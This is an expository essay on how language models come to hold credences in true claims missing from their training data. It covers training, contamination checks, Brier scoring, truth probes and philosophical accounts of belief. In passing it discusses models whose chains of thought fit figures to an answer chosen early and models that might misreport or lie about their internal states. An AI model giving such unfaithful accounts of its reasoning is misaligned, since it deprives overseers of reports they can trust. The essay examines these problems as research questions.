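# How language models assign credence to true propositions they have never seen

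## How a language model is trained and questioned, and what counts as unseen

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, called its corpus, and people then ask it about almost anything, including matters that no document in the corpus covers. For example, the English footballer Tommy Lawton, born in 1919, was older than the actress Nina Foch, born in 1924. Many pages give one birth year or the other, but there is little reason for anyone to have written down the comparison. Models still answer such questions correctly more often than they would by guessing. It is partly a philosophical and partly an experimental question how a program that learns from existing text can favour a true claim that the text does not contain, and where that ability fails.

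In philosophy, a proposition is the claim a sentence expresses. It is either true or false, and many different sentences can express it. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Researchers try to estimate a model's credences in several ways, such as asking it for a percentage, but they disagree about what the resulting numbers measure.

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) asks for individual people's birth years, including Lawton's and Foch's. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, yes-or-no questions comparing two people's birth years. They used only people whose birth years the model could already state. The model got 75.6% right with the best of ten phrasings and 50%, the same as guessing, with the worst. When they altered the part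 of the model's internal state that encodes the second person's birth year, its answers flipped more often than after random alterations. This is decent evidence that the model at least sometimes looks up both years and compares them.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) had ten models compare rivers by length, cities by population and so on. They note that the Web contains no direct comparison for most such pairs. The models often relied on how famous the items were, or on the order of the names in the question, although they would have done better by stating the two figures and comparing them. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. So a model that answers correctly about Lawton and Foch may have recalled both dates, or may be right only because the question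 named Lawton first.

### Next-token training and the base model

Training starts by cutting the corpus into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the model as a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model puts most of the probability on "France".

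The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, and the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. An algorithm then shifts the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps across the corpus.

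A model achieves the lowest average loss over many passages when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70 times in 100 and with "Sydney" 30 times. If nothing else in the context helps predict which city a writer will name, the best probabilities are 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney". They would still be the best if Sydney were the capital and writers gave the same answers, because the loss depends on what the text says and not on whether it is true.

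To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, the input asks who directed *Fight Club*, and the program may draw "David", add it to the input and then draw "Fincher".

Next-token training alone produces a base model, which only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further to act as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. The base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then from 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and finally from long documents. The institute then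 trained it on example answers to imitate, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for, say, a correct solution to a mathematics problem. For the larger of the two model sizes, the base stages took about 47 days and the assistant stages about nine.

The distinction between base model and assistant is less sharp than the names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in those 100 billion tokens, so their base model is trained on the question-and-answer format before any assistant training. The later training still matters a good deal for credence. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models with their assistant versions, in some cases stage by stage, and concludes that this training changes how a model turns its internal representations into outputs. A probability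 from an assistant therefore may not be a good guide to its base model, or vice versa.

### Immediate answers and chains of thought

A model can give an immediate answer or first write out its reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. Developers can build either behavior into a model. Ettinger and colleagues made two versions of one Olmo 3 base model, an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons in writing first. Experimenters can also ask a model for either kind of answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, told models either to answer "step by step" or to answer directly with no other text.

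Letting a model write a chain of thought before it answers can decide whether it correctly judges a claim that no document states. Each intermediate result it writes becomes part of the input for the next token. "Lawton, 1919. Foch, 1924. Lawton is older" turns one question that the corpus does not answer into two that it does, plus a trivial comparison. A model that answers immediately with a single token has to do all of this in one pass through the network. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of naming the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, answered 60% of such questions correctly without writing anything first, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 answered 31%.

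Lehmann and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models on their comparisons by 5 to 9 percentage points, less than one might expect for a task that only requires looking up two numbers and comparing them. When they read samples of the reasoning, they found that the models had often settled on an answer early and then produced figures to fit it. A chain of thought can therefore improve a model's accuracy without faithfully recording how the model reached its answer.

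### Unseen sentences and unseen propositions

Almost any sentence of reasonable length is new. According to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), a short run of words in a fresh document will often occur somewhere in a large corpus by chance, but the probability drops rapidly as the run gets longer. Models constantly handle sentences they have not seen, and we can infer little about truth from that.

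An unseen proposition is one that no text in the corpus states in any wording, so unseen propositions are much rarer than unseen sentences. If some page gives 1919 as Lawton's year of birth, the sentence "Lawton's life began in 1919" may be unseen, but the corpus already contains the proposition it expresses.

The claim that Lawton was older than Foch, by contrast, is an entailed claim. Assuming that no page makes the comparison, the proposition is unseen, but it follows logically from two propositions that pages do state. Balesni and colleagues built their entailed claims from fiction. In one example, a character called Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so Russ's spouse was born in Showing, whether or not anyone writes it down. The premises have to be true statements in the corpus. Web text often contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows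 from a contradiction, so without that restriction every claim would count as entailed.

Often the corpus contains evidence about a claim but does not settle it, which makes the claim a supported claim. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of whether a given country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. Documents from early 2023 about interest rates, factory orders and past downturns make a recession more or less probable, but they do not establish whether one will happen.

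Arbitrary facts are at the far end. These are unseen truths that no pattern in the corpus distinguishes from their alternatives, such as a stranger's birthday. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) went out and found others for *Confidence Bench*, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Even a perfect reasoner who had read the entire corpus and knew which documents to trust would assign different credences in these cases. It would be certain of reworded and entailed claims, and would give a supported claim whatever probability the evidence warrants. For the birthday, it would assign about 1/365 to each date, since a higher credence in the true date would be luck.

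### Hard cases

A fact stated only in English documents does not count as unseen when somebody asks about it in Persian, because sentences in the two languages can say the same thing. The model may still behave as though the fact were unseen. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model of 572 million parameters trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of 500 test facts. The model then chose the right Persian answer from five closely matched options 32.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% when trained on the full Persian text and 26.0% before any Persian training. So some knowledge transferred from English, but not much. Larger models have the same trouble. Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, asked eight models,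 including some of the best of the time, about facts with an article in only one of twelve language editions of Wikipedia, and the models struggled to answer in the other eleven languages. It still seems best to call such a claim reworded, because the categories describe what the corpus contains, even when a model fails to use it.

Large sums raise the opposite worry, that "entailed" covers too much. Almost certainly no document states that 48,271,936 + 70,615,208 = 118,887,144. There are about 8 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so even if each of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens were a complete sum, the corpus would hold fewer than one in a thousand of them. Since textbooks state the rules of addition, the answer is an entailed claim, like the comparison of Lawton and Foch. But so is every theorem that follows from printed axioms, however long its proof. A claim counts as entailed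 if the corpus settles it, no matter how much work it takes to find that out. Small calculations, on the other hand, are often already in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, checked a model's solution to a competition problem against its training data and found that one step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared there word for word.

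Some claims appear in the corpus only as denials. Suppose several pages say Nina Foch never won an Academy Award and none says she did. The proposition that she won one is strictly unseen under the definition, but the corpus still settles it. An experimenter who wants an open question therefore has to search for both the claim and its negation. Denials can also be wrong. Geology textbooks from 1930 might mention continental drift only to reject it. For a model trained on those books, continental drift would be a supported claim, though most of the evidence in them would be against it, and a sensible reader of the same books would give this true proposition a low credence.

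A denial shares nearly all its words with the claim it denies, which can make the two hard for a model to distinguish. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, report that models often miss the change in meaning when a question contains a negation. One suggested cause is that popular training datasets contain too little negation, an explanation that *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) repeats from earlier work. If a claim appears in the training data only in denials, a model may therefore give it more credence than those denials justify.

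### How experimenters secure novelty

Nobody can read several trillion tokens of training data to make sure that a claim is missing. Experimenters use a handful of other methods, but none of them guarantees that the model never saw the claim.

The most controlled way to test a model on unseen propositions is to invent the facts. Balesni and colleagues trained models on statements about made-up characters like Russ and Hay, so that any correct conclusion about them had to come from combining those statements. Inventing facts rules out prior exposure, but it can make a model look less capable than it is. The same models that could not combine two invented facts in an immediate answer could do so when one of the facts was real, so the failure partly reflects the artificial way the models learned the invented facts. Balesni and colleagues warn against both spurious failure on synthetic facts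 and spurious success on real ones, where the model may have memorized the answer.

Instead of inventing new facts, researchers can delete real ones from the corpus before training, but it is hard to delete them completely. Oji and colleagues first removed only the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy in Persian was still 40.0%, compared with 32.4% once they removed every mention of the subject. They attribute the difference to the surrounding document, which still connects the subject and the answer when no single sentence does. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference.

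Another approach is to ask about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the corpus is supposed to end, because the corpus should not contain their outcomes. The stated date can be wrong, and *OracleProto* (2026) notes that effective cutoffs vary with the source and the topic. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, whose cutoff OpenAI gave as October 2023. Asked about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year, the model responded that it had no information. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it responded with the day, 15 November, and the city. Paleka and colleagues concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a strict upper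 limit as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards.

Even with a sound training cutoff, a question can reveal its own answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine testing a forecaster in 2025 on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer by 2025, the answer must be no. A search engine can also reveal later information, even when results are limited to old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology came up prominently, because today's search engines rank old pages by what has mattered since. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing a model to disregard what it learned after a certain date fails because models cannot reliably identify which parts of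 their knowledge are too recent.

Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is not a valid test for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did markedly better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that auditors read as leakage. Their scores fell on later questions because what a model has learned goes stale as events move away from its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are, cannot distinguish staleness from leakage without outside information, such as a second model known to be free of leakage.

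Experimenters can also write their own questions and keep them private, though the answers may still be public. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 questions by hand. The answer to one is the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, which may well be in the corpus. The answer to their kiosk question seems less likely to be there. Yet on the 50 questions they classed as unknowable, each with four options, the stronger models chose correctly far more than a quarter of the time. Some pattern must have favoured the right options, and to that extent these were supported claims rather than arbitrary facts. Outsiders cannot identify the pattern because the questions are secret.

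The last resort is to search the training corpus, which is possible only for the few models whose developers publish it. The system of Liu and colleagues checks a model's output against 4.6 trillion tokens in under five seconds, but it finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded claims. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reworded material goes undetected. The researchers searched Olmo 3's assistant training data and 1% of its earlier training text for items with the same content as well-known test problems in different words. For MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, they found at least one such duplicate of every problem. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. They also counted more general problems that subsume the test item as duplicates, so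 some of these would count as entailed rather than reworded, but the result still shows that standard filters miss reworded text.

Searching by meaning works better because it can find paraphrases. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes such a search over the complete pretraining corpora of two small model families. But similarity of meaning is a matter of degree, and a claim and its denial can look very similar. The result also depends on how many matches are checked, so finding no duplicate may only mean that the search stopped too early. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces when they checked only the closest match, and for 75.9% when they checked the closest hundred.

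A stricter rule applies to entailed claims. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions like which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but excluded any whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. This rules out the Johansson question, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" have plainly appeared together. The rule discards many good questions, but a correct answer to any remaining question is hard to attribute to association.

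### Calibration and the Brier score

Even when a model has clearly never seen a claim, its credence in that one claim is hard to judge. If it gives 0.8 to a claim that turns out to be false, it may have made a mistake or been unlucky. The difference becomes clear over many claims. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that 80% of the claims to which it gives 0.8 are true.

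The Brier score grades each credence separately and then takes the average. For a credence *p* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, the cost is (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better. A credence of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Exaggeration does not pay. If claims of a certain sort are true with probability *q*, then stating *p* costs on average

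*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For claims that are true 80% of the time, stating 0.8 costs 0.16 on average, while stating 1 costs 0.20.

Because the penalty is the square of the error, small leaks also do disproportionate harm to the experiment. Suppose a model would give a true claim 0.6 without a leak, for a penalty of 0.16, and a stray document moves it halfway to certainty, to 0.8. The penalty falls to 0.04, so the model gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie derive this result in general form.

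Calibration alone is a weak achievement. If 60 of 100 claims are true, the base rate (the share of true claims) is 0.6. We can compare three ways of assigning credences to these claims.

| Credences | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every claim | Yes | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for 50 claims, of which 45 are true; 0.3 for the other 50, of which 15 are true | Yes | 0.15 |
| 0.99 for the same first 50 claims; 0.01 for the other 50 | No | 0.196 |

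Always stating the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which claims are true. The overconfident credences in the bottom row are badly calibrated, but they score better because they separate true claims from false ones.

The ability to tell true claims from false ones does not always make up for overconfidence. On a question with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average, where lower is better. Five of the fifteen models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse than that, although each of the five chose the right option more than half the time. The two best models scored 0.103. These scores mean little without the base rate, which is the share of claims that are true. If only 5% of the claims in a set are true, a program that answers 0.05 every time makes no distinction between true and false claims, yet it scores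 0.0475, less than half what the two best models scored on their test.

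## What it is for a model to have a credence

Scoring a model's credences requires identifying them first. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. But this is the probability that the text occurs, so it can be much higher for a false sentence than for a true one.

Length alone can make a sentence's probability tiny. Keeling and Street point out that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 70,000. A careful fifty-word account of Tommy Lawton's career will therefore tend to be much less probable than the false sentence "Lawton was a goalkeeper" (he was a centre-forward). Averaging over the words would correct for length, but not for what people like to write. Writers have repeated the myth that humans use only ten per cent of their brains so often that a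 model will give "brains" a very high probability after "Humans use only ten per cent of their".

A claim's probability is also divided among its different wordings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model assessing a patient, where "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for urgency is 0.60 both times. Dixon warns that even this total measures only language, and needs calibrating before anyone treats it as the probability that the patient's case is urgent.

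A credence attaches to a proposition, so it cannot vary with the proposition's wording. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by assigning probabilities to possible states of the world and defining the credence in an answer as the total probability of the states in which that answer is correct. "Lawton was older than Foch" and "Foch was younger than Lawton" are true in the same states, so they must have the same credence. Real models often violate this condition, which is one reason to ask whether they have credences at all.

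### Four measures applied to one claim

Suppose a researcher wants a model's credence in the unseen claim that Lawton was older than Nina Foch. There are four common ways to get a number. (The readings for this claim are hypothetical.)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "True". For example, the model might answer "Lawton" and then give "True" a probability of 0.8. Across trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. Models tended to assign too much probability to their own answers, but their evaluations improved when the prompt first listed several answers they had produced. The tests mixed questions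 whose answers were probably in the training corpus with questions whose answers were not, so they are only indirect evidence about unseen claims.

A model's calibration depends heavily on the format of the question. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the prompt lists all the options and probability is not split among paraphrases of the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

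A researcher can instead ask "Who was older, Lawton or Foch?" a hundred times and count the answers. If 75 name Lawton, the estimate is 0.75. This depends on a setting called the temperature, *T*, which the user chooses. The network gives each token a raw score *x*, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*).

If the model gives Lawton 0.75 and Foch 0.25 at temperature 1, then Lawton gets 0.90 at temperature 0.5 and 0.63 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all tokens rather than discarding improbable ones. This choice is principled, but it may not give the best calibrated numbers. Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant models looked badly calibrated until they adjusted the temperature. Agreement among repeated answers can also come from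 a bias. A model that favours whichever name comes first will give the same answer nearly every time, so the researcher also has to swap the names.

Verbalized confidence is the simplest measure. The researcher asks how confident the model is that Lawton was older, and it writes "85%". Since the program draws tokens at random, another attempt might yield 70% or 95%, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly reveal a credence. Asking repeatedly would deal with the randomness, but the model may also produce whatever number suits the conversation, which is a harder problem. Dixon found that, on professional market text, probabilities derived from the model's language did better than the percentages it printed.

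The fourth measure uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output, instead of its answer. A researcher runs statements known to be true or false through the model and records the activations for each. The researcher then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the true statements from the false ones using only those activations. Given the activations for "Lawton was older than Foch", the probe might return a probability of 0.65 that the statement is true.

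The four readings are now 0.8, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.65, and the methods don't show which of them, if any, is the model's credence.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers describe a model as confident, they generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for something else. It cannot be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers also describe models as confident about film directors and capital cities. Nor is it shorthand for any useful number that a model can be made to produce. If researchers wanted only calibrated numbers, a model that imitated a well-calibrated person would be enough. But many of them want honest models, and they point out that such an imitator could be calibrated while misreporting its own state. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions. Dixon, for example, disclaims any access to a model's "true belief".

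If researchers speak literally when they attribute a credence to a language model, they mean that the credence is a real state inside the model. Some economists treat credences as a convenient summary of a person's choices, without claiming anything about what happens in the person's head. Keeling and Street think researchers on language models cannot mean this, because those researchers hope that credences will explain how a model processes a question. So a model's credence would have to play the same role in producing its behaviour as a human's credence does, even though the model is made of different material.

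It is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model's statement that it is fairly sure is weak evidence, because training teaches it to talk as people do. Better evidence would be an ability that credences explain best. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps by using graded internal states about what is where. But statistical patterns in language might be enough to explain this ability. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a proposition is true, so the activations carry information about truth, but the underlying state might not be a belief. If a model had stronger desires about true propositions than about false ones, a probe could use those desires to predict truth. Even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing.

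*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) raises a different doubt. It argues that a base model's internal states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, whereas someone who only imagines it has not. Training corrects a base model only for predicting text badly. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, that picture would be doing what it was supposed to do, so its falsity would not make it defective.

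On Hofweber and colleagues' account, later training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes a goal of its internal states, and those states can become beliefs. Giving the model a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on a corpus that the developers chose for its truth. They admit that human raters can reward only what they believe is true, and leave open how close the connection to truth must be.

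In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reject the argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, though it may not. Biologists and philosophers have described environments in which accurate beliefs help an organism and others in which having beliefs at all is a disadvantage. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore consider whether language models have beliefs to be a largely empirical question.

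Hofweber and colleagues would reply that a true picture of the world can be useful for prediction even if it isn't held to a standard of truth. They hold that a model trained on text selected for its truth may have beliefs, but one trained on text that merely happens to be true does not. Oddly, if the two texts were the same word for word, the two models could be identical, and no experiment could show which of them had beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues' theory may still be right about what "belief" means, but Levinstein and Herrmann's question is more useful to someone who wants to know what a model will answer about Lawton and Foch.

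In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose testing whether a model has a credence by inferring a single degree of belief from some of its outputs and checking whether that number predicts its responses to new prompts. It does for highly capable models, and the predictions generally improve with capability. The economists would be more satisfied with this than Keeling and Street, who require a state that causes the behaviour, not just a number that predicts it. But if one number predicts answers to many different prompts, a common internal cause becomes more likely.

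### From "yes" to a number

Even if a model has credences, its output probabilities belong to tokens, so some rule has to connect the two. Hofweber and colleagues build one up from the question "Is it the case that *p*?" Suppose *p* is the claim about Lawton and Foch, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50. Taking 0.50 as the credence would be too low, because the model can also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". Suppose those answers add another 0.10. The total of 0.60 is still too low if some of the remaining probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the matter. So they compare assent only with dissent. If "no" and its equivalents have 0.15 between them, the credence is

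cr(*p*) = assent / (assent + dissent) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

Keeling and Street consider the same formula but reject it because it leaves out answers like "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the claim without affirming or denying it. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.04, "no" 0.01 and "unsure" 0.95 would also get a credence of 0.80, which seems absurd. And it is unclear how to combine, say, a 70% probability of answering "yes" with a 12% probability of answering "probably".

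Hofweber and colleagues leave hedged answers out of the calculation of credence because a model ought to say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and nobody could check this if the hedges had already gone into the calculation. That is a good reason to exclude them, but it does not help with a model that is nearly always unsure. An experimenter who uses the formula should at least report how much of the probability it discards.

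Keeling and Street's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the output probabilities change when the question changes from "Did Lawton come before Foch?" to "Is it true that Lawton came before Foch?", although the proposition is the same. The effect can be large, as El-Shangiti and colleagues' comparisons of birth years showed. Any rule that relies on a single question therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of wording. Averaging over many wordings is the natural remedy, but Keeling and Street want an independent reason to think that the average would track a credence.

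The formula does not guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since a believer can be irrational. But they think the credences of a model trained for truthfulness should add up to 1, and they rely on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the claim that Lawton was older and 0.6 to its negation. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if Lawton was older, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if not. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, like the first pair here, there is a coherent set with lower error whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues think this argument does not apply to a base model, because accuracy is not its purpose.

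The formula also assumes that the model's answers reflect what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that can lie, meaning one that can assert the opposite of what it believes. This is partly why researchers turned to probes.

### What probes detect

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, using simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts, which were not among the training topics. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance, on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth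 in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

A probe could learn many properties other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks", among others. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they already know to be true or false, and on those statements all these properties nearly coincide with truth. This is a particular problem for unseen propositions. No textbook asserts that Lawton was older than Foch, and hardly anyone has an opinion on it. A probe that detects whether a claim is commonly believed could be almost perfect on its training data and still be useless for unseen propositions.

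Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method for training a probe on a model's activations without true/false labels. The probe learns to assign a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and it is penalized for probabilities near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to recognize which sentences contained a negation. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 does not ensure that the probe tracks truth, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is not both. The penalty also prevents the outputs from being read as credences, since a probe that returns 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its penalty by returning 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

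A probe may predict truth accurately without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can do very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle does not act on them. High accuracy establishes only the first of three conditions that Levinstein and Herrmann borrow from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use them, and it must be possible for them to be wrong.

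Newer probes work better, but researchers disagree about how far they generalize. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of factual truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on other kinds of honesty and lying did not always work on factual truth, and one scored 0.28 on a scale where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on all of these types together did well on all of them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that the activation patterns marking truth differ from task to task. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

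A probe might also detect plausibility instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this possibility for false but reasonable-sounding statements that people of an earlier era believed. The difference in activations between these statements and ones that were false even by the standards of the time was almost unrelated to the difference between true and false statements. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper warns that its probes may still track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

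### Claims that nobody has considered

All four measures involve giving the model the claim, so none of them can show that the model had a credence in it beforehand. The same problem arises for people. Hardly anyone has considered whether wild zebras wear overcoats, an example the philosopher Daniel Dennett used in the 1970s. Yet it seems wrong to say that people start believing that zebras don't wear overcoats only when somebody asks. Philosophers call such a belief tacit. People have far too many tacit beliefs to store each one separately.

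Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that people store a core of beliefs and also believe whatever obviously follows from them. This fits the comparison of Lawton and Foch, which follows from their birth years. It also explains why nobody tacitly believes that 48,271,936 + 70,615,208 = 118,887,144, although everyone who can add knows the rules for working it out. But what is obvious depends on who is reasoning. A model may be able to state both birth years and still get the comparison wrong when it has to answer immediately, in which case the consequence is not obvious to it.

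Another suggestion is that people tacitly believe whatever they would agree to if asked. William Lycan argued in "Tacit Belief" (1986) that this readiness to agree is not enough, because the question can create the opinion. An opinionated person will answer a question about Peruvian tax law at once, despite having had no view on it a moment earlier. Hofweber and colleagues' formula is open to the same objection, since it yields a number for any proposition. They present this as a strength, and it is one for comparing models, but the number might describe only what the model is disposed to come up with.

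Mark Crimmins proposed in 1992 that someone tacitly believes a claim if it is *as if* they had stored it. We can test a model for this by checking whether its answers stay consistent. If it behaved as if it had stored the claim that Lawton was older, it would give much the same answer however the question was worded and whichever name came first, and it would also put Lawton first when listing people by age. A model whose accuracy falls to chance under some phrasings fails this test. Smolin and Wilder's method is close to such a test because it requires one inferred belief to predict responses to new prompts.

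Many models will pass such a test only in part. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief allows for partial belief. He holds that to believe something is to match a typical profile of dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways. When someone matches the profile only partly, it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe it. A model that gets the comparison right only when the question names Lawton first would be such a case. But the profile also includes conscious experiences, such as surprise at learning that one was wrong, and models may have none.

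Experiments can sometimes distinguish a stored credence from one produced on demand. El-Shangiti and colleagues flipped a model's answers by altering its encoding of one birth year. That result would be surprising if the model had stored the comparison of birth years as a separate item, but expected if it worked the comparison out from the dates.

When a model produces a credence on demand, the number depends on how much reasoning it does first. The same model might give the claim about Lawton 0.6 in an immediate answer and 0.97 after writing down both dates. There seems little point in asking which is its real credence. People's credences also change with reasoning. Someone may be unsure whether 391 is prime, then spend a minute on it and become certain that it is not, because it is 17 × 23. For unseen claims, it is better to speak of a model's credence under a given way of asking, and to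 expect different ways to give different numbers. The case for calling the number a credence at all is stronger when it stays the same under rewordings that don't change the amount of reasoning.

### Statements about invented things

A harsher test uses statements about things that do not exist. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) invented cities, drugs and words, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They counted a statement as "neither" whenever a probe did not assign it exactly one label. Even so, across 16 open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classed these statements as true or as false. A confident reading from a two-way probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has any information about the claim. A reading of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because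 the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read its activations.

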